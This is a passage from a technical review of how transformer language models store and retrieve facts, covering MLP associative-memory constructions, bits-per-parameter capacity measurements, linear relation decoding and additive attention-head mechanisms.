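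How many weights an MLP needs also depends on how closely the answers' vectors are packed. Suppose one answer has the vector (1, 0) and another has (2, 0). The model scores each answer by its dot product with the output. An output of (1, 0) matches the first answer but scores 1 for it and 2 for the second, so the model chooses the second. An output of (−1, 0) scores −1 and −2, so the model chooses the first. The researchers derived a measure called decodability from cases like this. It is the smallest margin between a right and a wrong answer, normalised for length, when the outputs are as good as possible. Decodability predicts the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs, with an R² above 97%.

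The third construction, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, is simpler. It uses a gated MLP, in which two sets of input weights each produce a number for every neuron and the neuron's activation is their product:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and A and G are random. B = Σ vφ(k)ᵀ, where φ(k) is the pattern of activations for the key k. This is the associative memory from before, with neuron activations as keys. The activations approximately square the overlap between the original keys, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. In the two-dimensional example, squaring gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the answers tie, but random keys in a large space rarely overlap that much.

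Garcia and colleagues analysed the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the score of its closest competitor. For random keys and values, the smallest margin over all facts satisfies

margin ≥ 1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is crosstalk. If crosstalk is 0.5, an MLP with four times as many neurons reduces it to 0.25. The margin is positive once md exceeds C²F log F, so the number of weights needed grows as F log F, at the same rate as the counting bound when there are about as many answers as facts. For keys and values that cluster together, the same rate holds with extra factors that measure the clustering.

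Garcia and colleagues describe this capacity as information-theoretically optimal, but the theorem treats weights as real numbers of unlimited precision, while the bound assumes a fixed number of bits per weight. With limited precision, the construction's total number of bits has an additional logarithmic factor.

In a transformer, the margin has to exceed zero by enough to absorb errors in the key, because attention gives the MLP only an approximate copy of it. These errors grow with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt. In the experiments, MLPs that stored every fact perfectly in isolation still gave wrong answers inside a transformer until their margins were clearly above zero.

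The best version of the construction, which fits its weights to the keys and values by least squares, needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained by gradient descent, and at most 3 times as many inside a one-layer transformer. Both counts grow at the same rate, so the theory explains why the number of weights needed is proportional to F log F, but gradient descent evidently produces a more compact way of storing facts than the construction does.

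Both teams also used fact-storing MLPs to edit facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to answer questions about who wrote which books, using a frozen MLP that already stored the facts. They then trained a new MLP on a revised list and swapped it in without changing anything else. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines success on the edited facts, rewordings and unedited facts, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Perplexity on the other tokens, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, rose by only 2%.

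The swap works so well partly because the researchers made the MLP a separate store from the start. In their earlier work, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and freeze some of the attention matrices to stop the transformer from memorising facts elsewhere. An MLP in a pretrained model does more than store a known list of facts, so nobody could simply write a replacement for it.

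### A short recipe for long weights

These constructions show that a network can have a short description in one sense but not in another. Garcia's recipe fits in a few lines of code that draw A and G at random, compute the activations for each key, and add up the products for B. Someone with the code, the random seed, the keys and the list of facts could reproduce every weight exactly.

The list makes up most of the description's length. Running the MLP on every key recovers all the answers, so the counting bound applies to any complete description of the weights, even if the code is short.

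Individual neurons don't become easier to interpret either. The output weights of neuron r are Σ v · φ_r(k), where φ_r(k) is the neuron's activation for the key k. Every fact contributes to this sum, with a coefficient that depends on two random projections of its key. If Pythia's lookup worked this way, the search for meaningful neurons would still have failed, but one paragraph would be enough to describe the mechanism correctly. Nobody has shown that Pythia's weights follow any such construction.

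Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP can be rewritten as an associative memory over a set of stored examples, provided the activation patterns for those examples vary in every direction. The rewritten MLP is a sum with one term for each example, weighted by how similar that example is to the current input. The formula fits on one line, but using it to predict an answer still requires all the terms.

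### Moving the facts into the embeddings

In all these constructions, the keys are random and the MLP stores the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, 2026) let the model learn its embeddings as well and found a mechanism that is closer to compact. For each of R relations, they gave each of N subjects one attribute drawn at random from a pool that all the relations share.

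For N subjects and R relations, a one-layer transformer can provably recall all NR facts with an embedding dimension of 6R log N + 1 and a three-layer MLP whose width is proportional to R log N. Each subject's embedding has R blocks, each encoding the answer for one relation. Michael Jordan's embedding might have one block for his sport, one for his team and one for his birthplace. The MLP keeps the block for the requested relation and suppresses the others.

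A neuron with the same form as the earlier detector for "Michael Jordan" can do this. Let a be a number between 0 and 1 from the sport block, and let g be 1 if the prompt asks for a sport and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(a + g − 1) equals a when the prompt asks for a sport and 0 when it doesn't. The neuron works the same way for every subject, so adding more athletes requires almost no extra neurons.

But each athlete still needs an embedding. The embedding table has N rows of about 6R log N numbers each, so its size grows as NR log N, as the counting bound requires. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is "similar" to that of other constructions. Their construction saves computation, because a model reads only one row of its embedding table per token but multiplies by all of its MLP weights.

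Trained models behaved much as the theorem predicts. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, an embedding dimension of 128 was enough for perfect recall. When the researchers froze the input embeddings at random values, 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions. They also fixed the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects N, and measured the smallest embedding dimension d that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, d grew with log N. With frozen embeddings, d grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP had a fixed width, and roughly as √N when the width was 4d. The frozen results are what one would expect if the facts have to fit into the remaining weights, because the size of the MLP is proportional to d at fixed width and to d² at width 4d.

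To test whether the MLP had become a general selector, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model and replaced all the facts with new random ones. For each relation, they had already fitted a linear map that reads the right attribute from a subject's embedding. They then calculated, for each subject, an embedding from which the same maps would read the new attributes, and put it into the model. The frozen MLP answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy. An MLP that had memorised particular subjects and answers could not do this.

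This is the best evidence so far for a compact mechanism in factual recall, because one small component works for any set of facts in the same format. However, the researchers had to write a new embedding for every subject, so they replaced the entire table of facts and kept only the mechanism that reads it.

Models that were too small to store every fact also tended to give a correct attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if they had named Jordan's team when asked for his sport. With 16 relations and only 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of errors were of this kind, compared with 0.37% if errors were random. Models with frozen embeddings made this error less often at a similar level of accuracy (39% against 84%), so the pattern of errors helps distinguish the two mechanisms.

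Questions that combine facts require more parameters. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, the model needs either an MLP wide enough to store all NR facts or embeddings that already contain the answers to every such combination. With ten relations and three steps, there are 1,000 combinations per subject. If the model can write down the intermediate answer, it can look up that person's embedding next, and it needs nearly as few parameters as for a single step.

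The mechanism is less compact in a real language model, where "Michael Jordan" spans several tokens and has no row in the embedding table. The early layers that combine those tokens into one representation must then store the table of facts in their weights. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for this and suggest that the same structure could appear in intermediate layers. If so, their selector accounts for attribute extraction, but subject enrichment still has to supply the facts.

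Their preliminary results on five pretrained models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters are consistent with this. They trained linear probes to predict the output vector of the right answer from the vector at the subject's last token, and tested them on subjects not used for training. When the subjects were people, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the ranking) rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the model. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. These experiments show that attributes are linearly readable, but they didn't test whether a general selector reads them.

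### Bits per parameter in trained models

The most recent measurement on facts comes from Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts with three relations and gave every entity its own token. For each dataset, they searched for the smallest model that could answer every question correctly. On the six largest datasets, which had 1,560 to 49,920 facts, these models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

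The paper's main finding is that the required dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grows exponentially with dimension. But the embedding table also gets a new row for every new entity, and its share of the weights rises from 25% in the smallest dataset to 99% in the largest. For 49,920 facts, the rest of the model has 4,617 weights. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so to store them alone, each of those weights would have to hold about 150 bits, far more than the computer uses to store a weight. The embeddings must therefore contain most of the table.

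In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed how many entities they involved. With fewer entities, the embedding table has fewer rows, and the model needs a larger dimension to compensate. Their results and the formula for the model's size are enough to calculate what happens to the total:

| | 9,216 entities, 1 relation | 144 entities, 64 relations |
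|---|---|---|
| Smallest dimension | 6 | about 46 |
| Total weights | about 56,000 | about 36,000 |
| Share of weights in the embedding table | 99% | 27% |
| Information in the facts | about 121,000 bits | about 66,000 bits |
| Bits per weight | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The models can evidently store the facts mostly in the embeddings or largely in other weights, and they need about the same number of parameters per bit either way. These models are very small, but the result supports the view that learned embeddings move the table without shrinking it much.

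Other measurements differ severalfold. Basareh and colleagues cite about 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li, who used synthetic biographies, and about 3.6 from Morris and colleagues, who used random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to a different family of small transformers and reports 0.78. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, report 0.5 to 1 bit for random binary sequences. They count all 100 bits of a sequence once the model predicts 90% of them correctly, so even this figure may be slightly too high.

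Part of the variation comes from training. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit at 100 times. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 repetitions. Measured capacity therefore depends on the training procedure, and a better one might store more. This uncertainty also affects estimates of a model's size from what it knows, such as those in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) for models with unpublished parameter counts. Assuming 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 2 would by itself reduce such an estimate by almost half.

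Still, in most of these studies, capacity is roughly proportional to the total number of weights. Nguyen and colleagues also tested which weights hold the memories. They trained a one-layer transformer on one set of sequences and then on another, after which it had forgotten the first. When they restored the MLP from before the switch but kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance. The MLP therefore held much of what was specific to those sequences, and it still worked with the new attention weights. The model also learned the second set much faster than the first, partly because it already had attention heads that could tell sequences apart.

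### Frequent facts and rare ones

Capacity doesn't determine which facts a model stores. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked almost 9,000 of them against databases. They fitted the results for 16 models with known sizes to

quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The two variables explained 60% of the variance across these models, and 74–94% within each of the four model families. A larger model can therefore make up for a rarer topic to some extent.

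Crosstalk offers a possible explanation. Facts that appear more often in training could leave a stronger signal, while a larger model has more room and so less interference. In the two-dimensional memory with Jordan, Ruth and Brett, suppose Jordan appears three times as often, so his product counts three times. His scores are now 3 for basketball and 1.4 for baseball, so the memory returns the right sport for him. But Ruth's key now gives 1.8 for basketball and 1 for baseball, and Brett's gives 2.4 and 1, so the memory returns the wrong sport for both.

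Smith and colleagues say that their data are consistent with this account but also with others. The number of works on a topic reflects both how often the topic appeared in a model's training data and how many different facts there are to learn. The models also selected which references to give, presumably the ones they could recall most reliably, so the scores don't show what share of each topic they had stored.

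### What correlated facts save

Everything so far concerns arbitrary facts, but real facts are partly predictable from one another. Suppose the 1,500 athletes play for 90 teams, 30 in each sport. Storing each athlete's team takes log₂90, or about 6.5 bits, and storing the sport separately takes another 1.6, for a total of about 12,100 bits across all the athletes. But the team determines the sport, so a model could store only each athlete's team and a 90-entry table of each team's sport, which takes about 9,900 bits.

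In general, log₂V should be replaced with the uncertainty that remains about an answer given the other information the model stores. An athlete's sport adds zero bits once the team is stored. The team itself may need nearly the full 6.5 bits, because little else about a player reveals it. Correlations can therefore greatly reduce the average number of bits per fact in a large collection, but the total still rises with every new player whose team the model can't infer.

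Basareh and colleagues tested whether transformers use such regularities. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half of the facts followed from the other half. In another, one of the three relations combined the other two, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, both datasets needed smaller models than random facts did, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. When they tuned just the learning rate and the batch size, the structured facts needed models as large as the random ones.

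## How later layers read out the requested attribute

In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the vector at "Jordan" may contain a sport, a team and a birthplace by the middle layers, but the model predicts the next token from the vector at "of". The stage that extracts the sport from the first vector and moves it to the second is a promising place to look for a compact mechanism, because the same steps could work for every athlete.

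### What a head can and can't select

If x_N is the vector at the last token and x_i the vector at token i, an attention head computes

weight_i ∝ exp((x_N W_Q) · (x_i W_K) / √k)

output = Σ weight_i · x_i W_V W_O

where k is the length of the vector x_N W_Q. After "plays the sport of", x_N contains information about the relation, so the head can give a high weight to a token that has a sport to offer. If it puts 70% of its weight on "Jordan", it adds 0.7 times the vector at "Jordan", multiplied by W_V W_O, to the vector at "of".

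An attention head's product W_V W_O is the same for every prompt. A head that turns athletes' vectors into sports will therefore add a sport whenever it attends to "Jordan", even if the prompt is about his team. The relation in the prompt can change only how strongly the head attends. The model can name the team only if other heads attend to "Jordan" or a later step favours teams over sports. Chughtai and colleagues found that heads differ in how much their output depends on the relation.

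### Extraction events

Geva and colleagues counted an extraction event in GPT-2 XL whenever the vector that an attention layer added to the last token had the model's final answer as its top-scoring token. The extraction rate, which is the share of prompts with at least one such event, was 68.2%, and the average prompt had 2.15 events. Most occurred in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject also harmed the model's predictions most.

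The researchers then blocked some of the last token's attention and counted again:

| What the last token can attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Extraction evidently needs both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the subject's last token and the final token alone give about two-thirds of the normal extraction rate, but in GPT-J they give less than half. Some of this loss may come from blocking the first token of the prompt. Other tokens may also pass on information about the subject, as Hochman and colleagues found in newer models.

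The 68.2% isn't a good estimate of how many facts attention retrieves. An event requires the answer to be the top token out of about 50,000, so the count misses facts where several layers each contribute a little to the answer. But it also includes cases where a late head only copies an answer already present at the last token.

Comparing the attention output with the subject's vector gives better evidence that attention does more than pass along whatever is most prominent at "Jordan". The extracted answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, but by definition it ranked first in the attention output. This could mean either that the heads select one attribute from many, or that the vector contains the attribute in a format the output matrix can't read directly and W_V W_O converts it.

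Geva and colleagues also looked for facts inside the heads. For each head, they multiplied W_V W_O by the token embeddings on both sides, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the right attribute among its ten highest-scoring outputs for one of the subject's tokens. One head links "iPod" to "Apple", and another links "ito", the end of the baseball player Barry Zito's name, to "pitcher". In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads had such links. Seven heads each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of prompts, and their strongest links covered hundreds of associations.

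If each of these links is a separate entry in a table, the extraction stage has to grow with the number of facts, just as the lookup does. But many of the links pair a place with its adjective, such as "Finland" and "Finnish", or part of a name with a nationality, such as "Sven" and "Swedish". One linear map from a feature for Finland to words about Finland could produce many such pairs at once, so the model could have many pairs without storing each one separately.

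### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map can replace everything between the subject's vector and the answer. Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and a the final vector from which the model predicts the attribute. For each relation r, they looked for a matrix W_r and a vector b_r such that, with vectors written as columns,

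a ≈ W_r s + b_r

They did not train the map. Instead, they measured how the model itself responds to small changes in s:

1. They took eight subjects whose attributes the model knows and placed the other seven as examples before each one.
2. For each subject, they computed the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each entry of a changes when each entry of s changes slightly.
3. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get W_r, and averaged a − Js to get b_r.
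4. They multiplied W_r by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

The last step was necessary because the Jacobians underestimate how much a changes from one subject to another. The actual change was about 2.5 times the predicted change for sports and about 4.2 times for capital cities. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the underestimate to normalisation steps in the model, which discard the length of a vector. The ratio would be 1 if the computation were exactly linear, so the model's computation isn't linear even where the map gives the right answers.

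The study covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including commonsense facts and linguistic ones such as the superlatives of adjectives. The main measure was how often the map's top token matched the model's top token for new subjects. Hernandez and colleagues call this faithfulness, but "agreement" is clearer here because "faithfulness" is also the name of a different measure for circuits.

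In GPT-J, the map recovered the attribute for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. Agreement was 93% for superlatives, 84% for capital cities and 78% for "plays the sport of". Rewording the prompt made little difference. Agreement averaged 59% across all relations. It was 43% without the factor β and 17% with β set to zero, which makes the map give the same answer for every subject. Maps that started from the subject's raw embedding did worse, as expected if the early layers first have to add the attributes.

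The map works poorly for some facts that the model knows. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method agreed with it more than 6% of the time. The map did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. But the map was fitted to only eight examples, which cover a tiny part of such a large set of answers, and a map fitted to hundreds of companies might do better.

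To check that the model depends on what the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran it backwards. Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar. If the map is right, adding

Δs = W_r⁻¹(a_guitar − a_trumpet)

to Davis's vector should make the model answer "guitar". In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W_r, because inverting those mostly amplifies noise. Such edits succeeded in about 81% of cases on average and 90% for sports. However, the researchers had chosen the layer and the approximation to make the edits work as well as possible. The edits show that the map finds directions that matter to the model, which is weaker than showing that the model computes W_r s + b_r.

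The maps can also recover an attribute that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J almost always repeated the falsehood, but the map applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true attribute first for 54% of the prompts and in the top three for 71%. In these cases, the subject's vector still contained the fact, and the error arose later.

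### Whether relations share a map

A map like this is the best candidate so far for a compact part of recall in a pretrained language model. It can be estimated from eight athletes and works for most athletes not used to estimate it. Teaching the model a thousand more basketball players would not require a larger W_r, as long as the early layers encode their sport the same way they do for other athletes.

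The matrix W_r for a relation r summarises the combined effect of many heads and MLPs. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, so each matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, and the matrices for about 360 relations would contain as many numbers as the whole model has parameters. The model must therefore produce the matrices for different relations from shared weights. The remaining question is whether these matrices have a simple common structure.

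Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tried to compress the maps for all 47 relations together. The simpler of their two designs has the form

W_r = P_out (c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + … + c_mT_m) P_in

P_in compresses the subject's vector to a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, and P_out expands the result back to full size. All relations share the small matrices T₁ to T_m. Only the weights c₁ to c_m differ between relations, and another matrix computes them from an embedding of the relation. With 50 dimensions on each side and 30 shared matrices, this takes about 607,000 parameters, compared with 788 million for 47 separate matrices.

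Networks with less than a million parameters were clearly more accurate than the separate maps estimated from Jacobians, which gave the right attribute 41% of the time. This comparison favours the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct answers. At the usual rate of about 2 bits per parameter, a million parameters could hold far more information than these facts contain. The networks did less well on new subjects, averaging 42% across a larger set of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common attribute. Still, when the researchers replaced the subjects' and attributes' vectors with random ones, small networks couldn't memorise the training facts, so the compression depends on structure that the language model provides.

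Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation to find out what the maps have in common. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were interchangeable, and any combination reached an accuracy of about 65%. Several relations whose answers involve a country formed a similar group. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", instead of representing particular relations.

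This makes the extraction stage more compact, because a model would need one map per property and there are fewer properties than relations. It can also make a map too coarse. A map that returns the country most strongly associated with a person gives the same answer for where she was born and where she works. Christ and colleagues deliberately built many of the overlaps into the larger dataset, so that dataset doesn't show how often natural relations share a property.

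A simple formula for producing maps would also have to work for relations outside the training set. For ordinary relations, the compressed networks produced working maps only when the new relation was nearly equivalent to one used in training. They did much better on arithmetic relations of the form "number plus X" or "number minus X". After training on some of these, they produced maps for others with an average accuracy of 96%. Arithmetic relations vary along a single numerical scale, while nothing comparable connects capitals, sports and chief executives.

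### Which attributes are easy to read

The differences between relations may come from the subject's vector more than from the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B, where agreement was 87.5% for countries' capitals but 7.5% for people's fathers. They used the neutral prompt "X is known for" to estimate one readout for each type of entity, such as countries or people, without using the relations or any examples of their answers. They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answer for each relation.

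Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the agreement of the linear maps. Differences in the number of subjects per answer did not explain this correlation. Rohweder and colleagues also had the model continue neutral prompts about people. The continuations included athletes' sports 69% of the time but people's fathers only 11% of the time. An attribute seems easiest to extract linearly when it is one of the first things the model would generate about the subject.

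They interpret this as a property of the subject's vector, but the evidence doesn't fully separate the vector's contribution from the readout's. The neutral readout also uses Jacobians of the later layers, so it measures both which attributes the vector contains and which ones those layers readily express.

The number of possible answers matters too. Maps for a name's gender and a landmark's continent did better than the neutral readout predicted, presumably because they have only a few answers to choose from. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer, did worse than predicted. Some high scores are also nearly meaningless. For 54 of 91 people, the first token of the model's answer about their university was "University", so a map that always returned this token would agree with the model 59% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues also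 compare only first tokens, but this can't explain most of their results, because maps that give a constant answer average 17%.

The compact part works best for attributes that many subjects share, such as sports and countries, and worst for arbitrary one-to-one facts, which take up the most storage per subject. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, a fixed mechanism reads one of thousands of answers from a short block of the subject's embedding, so this weakness isn't inevitable. If GPT-J doesn't encode chief executives this way, its later layers must do some of the lookup and would have to grow with the number of companies.

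### When MLPs do the extraction

MLPs at the last token could do such a lookup. Geva and colleagues found that the top token from these MLPs matched the final answer for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J. Attention matched it much more often (68.2% and 76.7%), so they regard attention as the main mechanism.

The balance between attention and MLPs can differ in other languages. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the measurement on three multilingual models. In two of them, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), MLPs extracted the answer for most languages even when no attention layer had done so first, though attention still dominated in English. In mT5, which processes the prompt with one stack of layers and generates the answer with another, most of the extraction came from the attention that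 connects the two stacks. In causal tracing, restoring late MLPs at the last token had a strong effect in all three models, which is consistent with these results.

An extraction event records when a word appears, which may be later than when the model retrieves the fact. Suppose attention brings a language-neutral representation of Germany to the last token, and an MLP turns it into the Spanish word "Alemania". The extraction would count as the MLP's, even though the MLP needs only a vocabulary with one entry per word and language, not a table of facts.

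In another experiment that fits this reading, Fierro and colleagues took the vector at the last token of a prompt in one language and inserted it into a prompt about a different subject in another language. The model then applied the relation and output language from the first prompt to the subject of the second. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the vector acquired the relation first and the language in later layers. The last token therefore seems to hold a request, such as "give the capital, in Spanish", that works for any subject. The linear maps leave this part out, because Hernandez and colleagues estimate a separate W_r for each relation without explaining how the model gets from the words of the prompt to the right map.

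### Learning to retrieve before learning the fact

If the request is separate from the facts, a model should be able to learn a new way of asking for facts before it learns the facts themselves. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training two copies of Pythia-410M in different ways. They invented 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and split them into two disjoint sets of 1,000.

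In the first stage, one copy saw the first set only as statements of the form "The capital of A is B." The other copy saw the same facts in five forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B.", a question, a dialogue and "Name the capital of A: B." The amount of text was the same. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on the second set, entirely as statements. Jang and colleagues then asked about 300 of the second-stage facts. Averaged over eight training runs, the share of exactly correct answers was:

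| Request | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had learned the facts about equally well in the form they were trained on, but only the copy with the varied history could retrieve them in response to the last two requests. The other copy's score on the last request stayed at zero even when it was trained four times as long on the second set. The researchers found the same difference when they trained on capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years together.

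The first-stage facts didn't have to be true or about capitals. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, average accuracy on the last two requests was still 68%, and after a first stage about currencies it was 94%. With statements only, it was 1%. In the first stage, the model must therefore have learned something other than the facts themselves, and this carried over to a thousand new facts, as a fixed extraction stage should.

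However, the skill is narrow. The request "- Capital of X:" appears in neither stage, but it is a first-stage form with a hyphen in front. The two requests that share no pair of adjacent tokens with any first-stage form improved much less. Most of the difficulty also seems to lie in the last few words. When the researchers changed the colon in "- Capital of X:" to "is", the copy trained only on statements answered 95% of the time. So the model may mainly have learned to treat a colon like "is", which is useful but far from a general ability to retrieve facts.

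Changes to the vector at the last token support this interpretation. Jang and colleagues gave the failing request with the hyphen to the copy trained only on statements, and replaced this vector in an early layer with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. It reached 95% when the vector came from a prompt about a different country, and 95% when it came from a prompt about currencies. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect. Adding one fixed direction, computed from prompts that don't mention capitals, raised accuracy to 92%. The model had already stored the facts but did not retrieve them because the request was in the wrong format.

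Storage depends on retrieval more than the reverse. In a final experiment, the researchers trained the model on new facts using statements alone, but during training they shifted the vector at the last token towards those of other request forms. They removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a request they hadn't used to compute the shift, was 94%, compared with 2% without the shift and 10% with a random one. If training had written each capital into its country's vector in a format that any request could read, the last token's vector during training should have mattered much less. The model seems to have tied each new fact to the kind of request that was active when it learned the fact.

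These facts were invented, and a small model was trained on each about eleven times, whereas pretraining text states well-known facts in many wordings. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60% of the requests with the hyphen after training only on statements, so varied pretraining may provide much of the skill that Pythia-410M had to learn. Jang and colleagues also didn't trace which heads or MLPs respond to the request. Their results are evidence for a small, shared way of turning different wordings into a common request, but they don't show whether one map then reads out the answer for every subject.

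## Recall as a sum of several mechanisms

Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads in Pythia 2.8B that extract sports and raise the score of "basketball" whenever they attend to "Jordan", even when the prompt asks which country he is from. The model still usually names the right country because other components raise the scores of many countries at once, and the United States also gets a contribution from components that respond to "Jordan".

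"Summing Up the Facts" calls recall additive if it meets three conditions. First, several components each directly raise the logit of the right answer. Second, they differ in which other tokens they raise. Third, their contributions add up on the right answer, even if some components would rank another token first on their own.

### A sum over three candidates

Suppose the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and can choose only among "basketball", "Chicago" and "baseball", each with a logit of 0. Heads that read the name add 2 to "basketball" and "Chicago", which both have to do with Jordan. Heads that read the relation add 2 to "basketball" and "baseball", which are both sports. Softmax turns the totals into these probabilities:

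| Active heads | basketball | Chicago | baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that read the name | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Those that read the relation | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Both | 79% | 11% | 11% |

Either group alone leaves a tie, and making one group stronger doesn't break it. If the heads that read the name add 4 instead of 2, "basketball" and "Chicago" get almost 50% each.

A real vocabulary has many more competitors. If each group adds b to the right answer, and n other tokens get b from only one group, the probability of the right answer is

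P = e^b / (e^b + n)

leaving aside tokens that get nothing. With b = 2 and n = 20, this is only 27%, but with b = 5 it is 88%. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a model can afford to raise some wrong answers slightly, as long as the right one ends up far enough ahead.

Addition fails when a subject has two attributes of the same type. Marie Curie was born in Poland and worked mostly in France. To get both facts right by addition, "was born in" must add more to Poland's score relative to France's than "worked in" does. For someone who was born in France and worked in Poland, it must add less. No set of scores meets both conditions, so these questions need a component whose output depends on the subject and the relation together.

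### Splitting a head's contribution by token

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand for ten relations, such as an athlete's sport, a landmark's country and a food's main macronutrient. They kept a prompt if the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it usually ranked first. With help from GPT-4, they listed two sets of wrong answers for each prompt. For Kobe Bryant's sport, the first set contains other attributes of Bryant (NBA, Lakers, USA) and the second contains other sports (tennis, golf, football). A component that raises the scores of the first set is responding to the subject, and one that raises the scores of the second is responding to the relation.

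Ordinary direct logit attribution gives one number per head for each answer. But a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so the researchers could split that number by token. Leaving aside rescaling, the token at position i contributes

weight_i · (x_i W_V W_O) · u_t

to the logit of answer t, where u_t is the column for t in the matrix that produces the logits. For example, head 15 in layer 22 adds 1.43 to the logit of "basketball" in the Michael Jordan prompt. About 0.40 of this comes from the name and 1.03 from "plays the sport of".

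They averaged these two parts over all prompts with the same relation and classified each head by their ratio:

- A subject head gets more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's.
- A relation head gets more than ten times as much from the relation's tokens as from the subject's.
- A mixed head falls between these limits.

The MLPs at the last token are the fourth mechanism. They read only one position, so this split doesn't apply to them.

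### The four mechanisms

Head 20 in layer 16, which reads out the sport in the simplified athlete circuit, is a subject head for sports. Chughtai and colleagues used the weights of subject heads as probes. When head 20 reads the vector at the end of Michael Jordan's name, the tokens it promotes most are "basketball" and "NBA". For the tennis player Roger Federer, they include "singles" and "ATP". Head 17 in layer 22 promotes basketball for basketball players, but it attends less to other athletes and doesn't extract other sports.

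Relation heads promote many answers of the requested type without favouring the right one. For the Jordan prompt, the strongest relation head promotes "games", "roles", "soccer" and "tennis", while "basketball" ranks only 31st. "Violin" ranks slightly higher than "basketball" because the head promotes things one can play, not only sports. These preferences hardly change between athletes. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance did not fall on average. For countries, the same swap slightly reduced the right answer's lead.

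Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", head 22 in layer 23 adds 0.96 to the score for "Italy" from the Colosseum's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's tokens.

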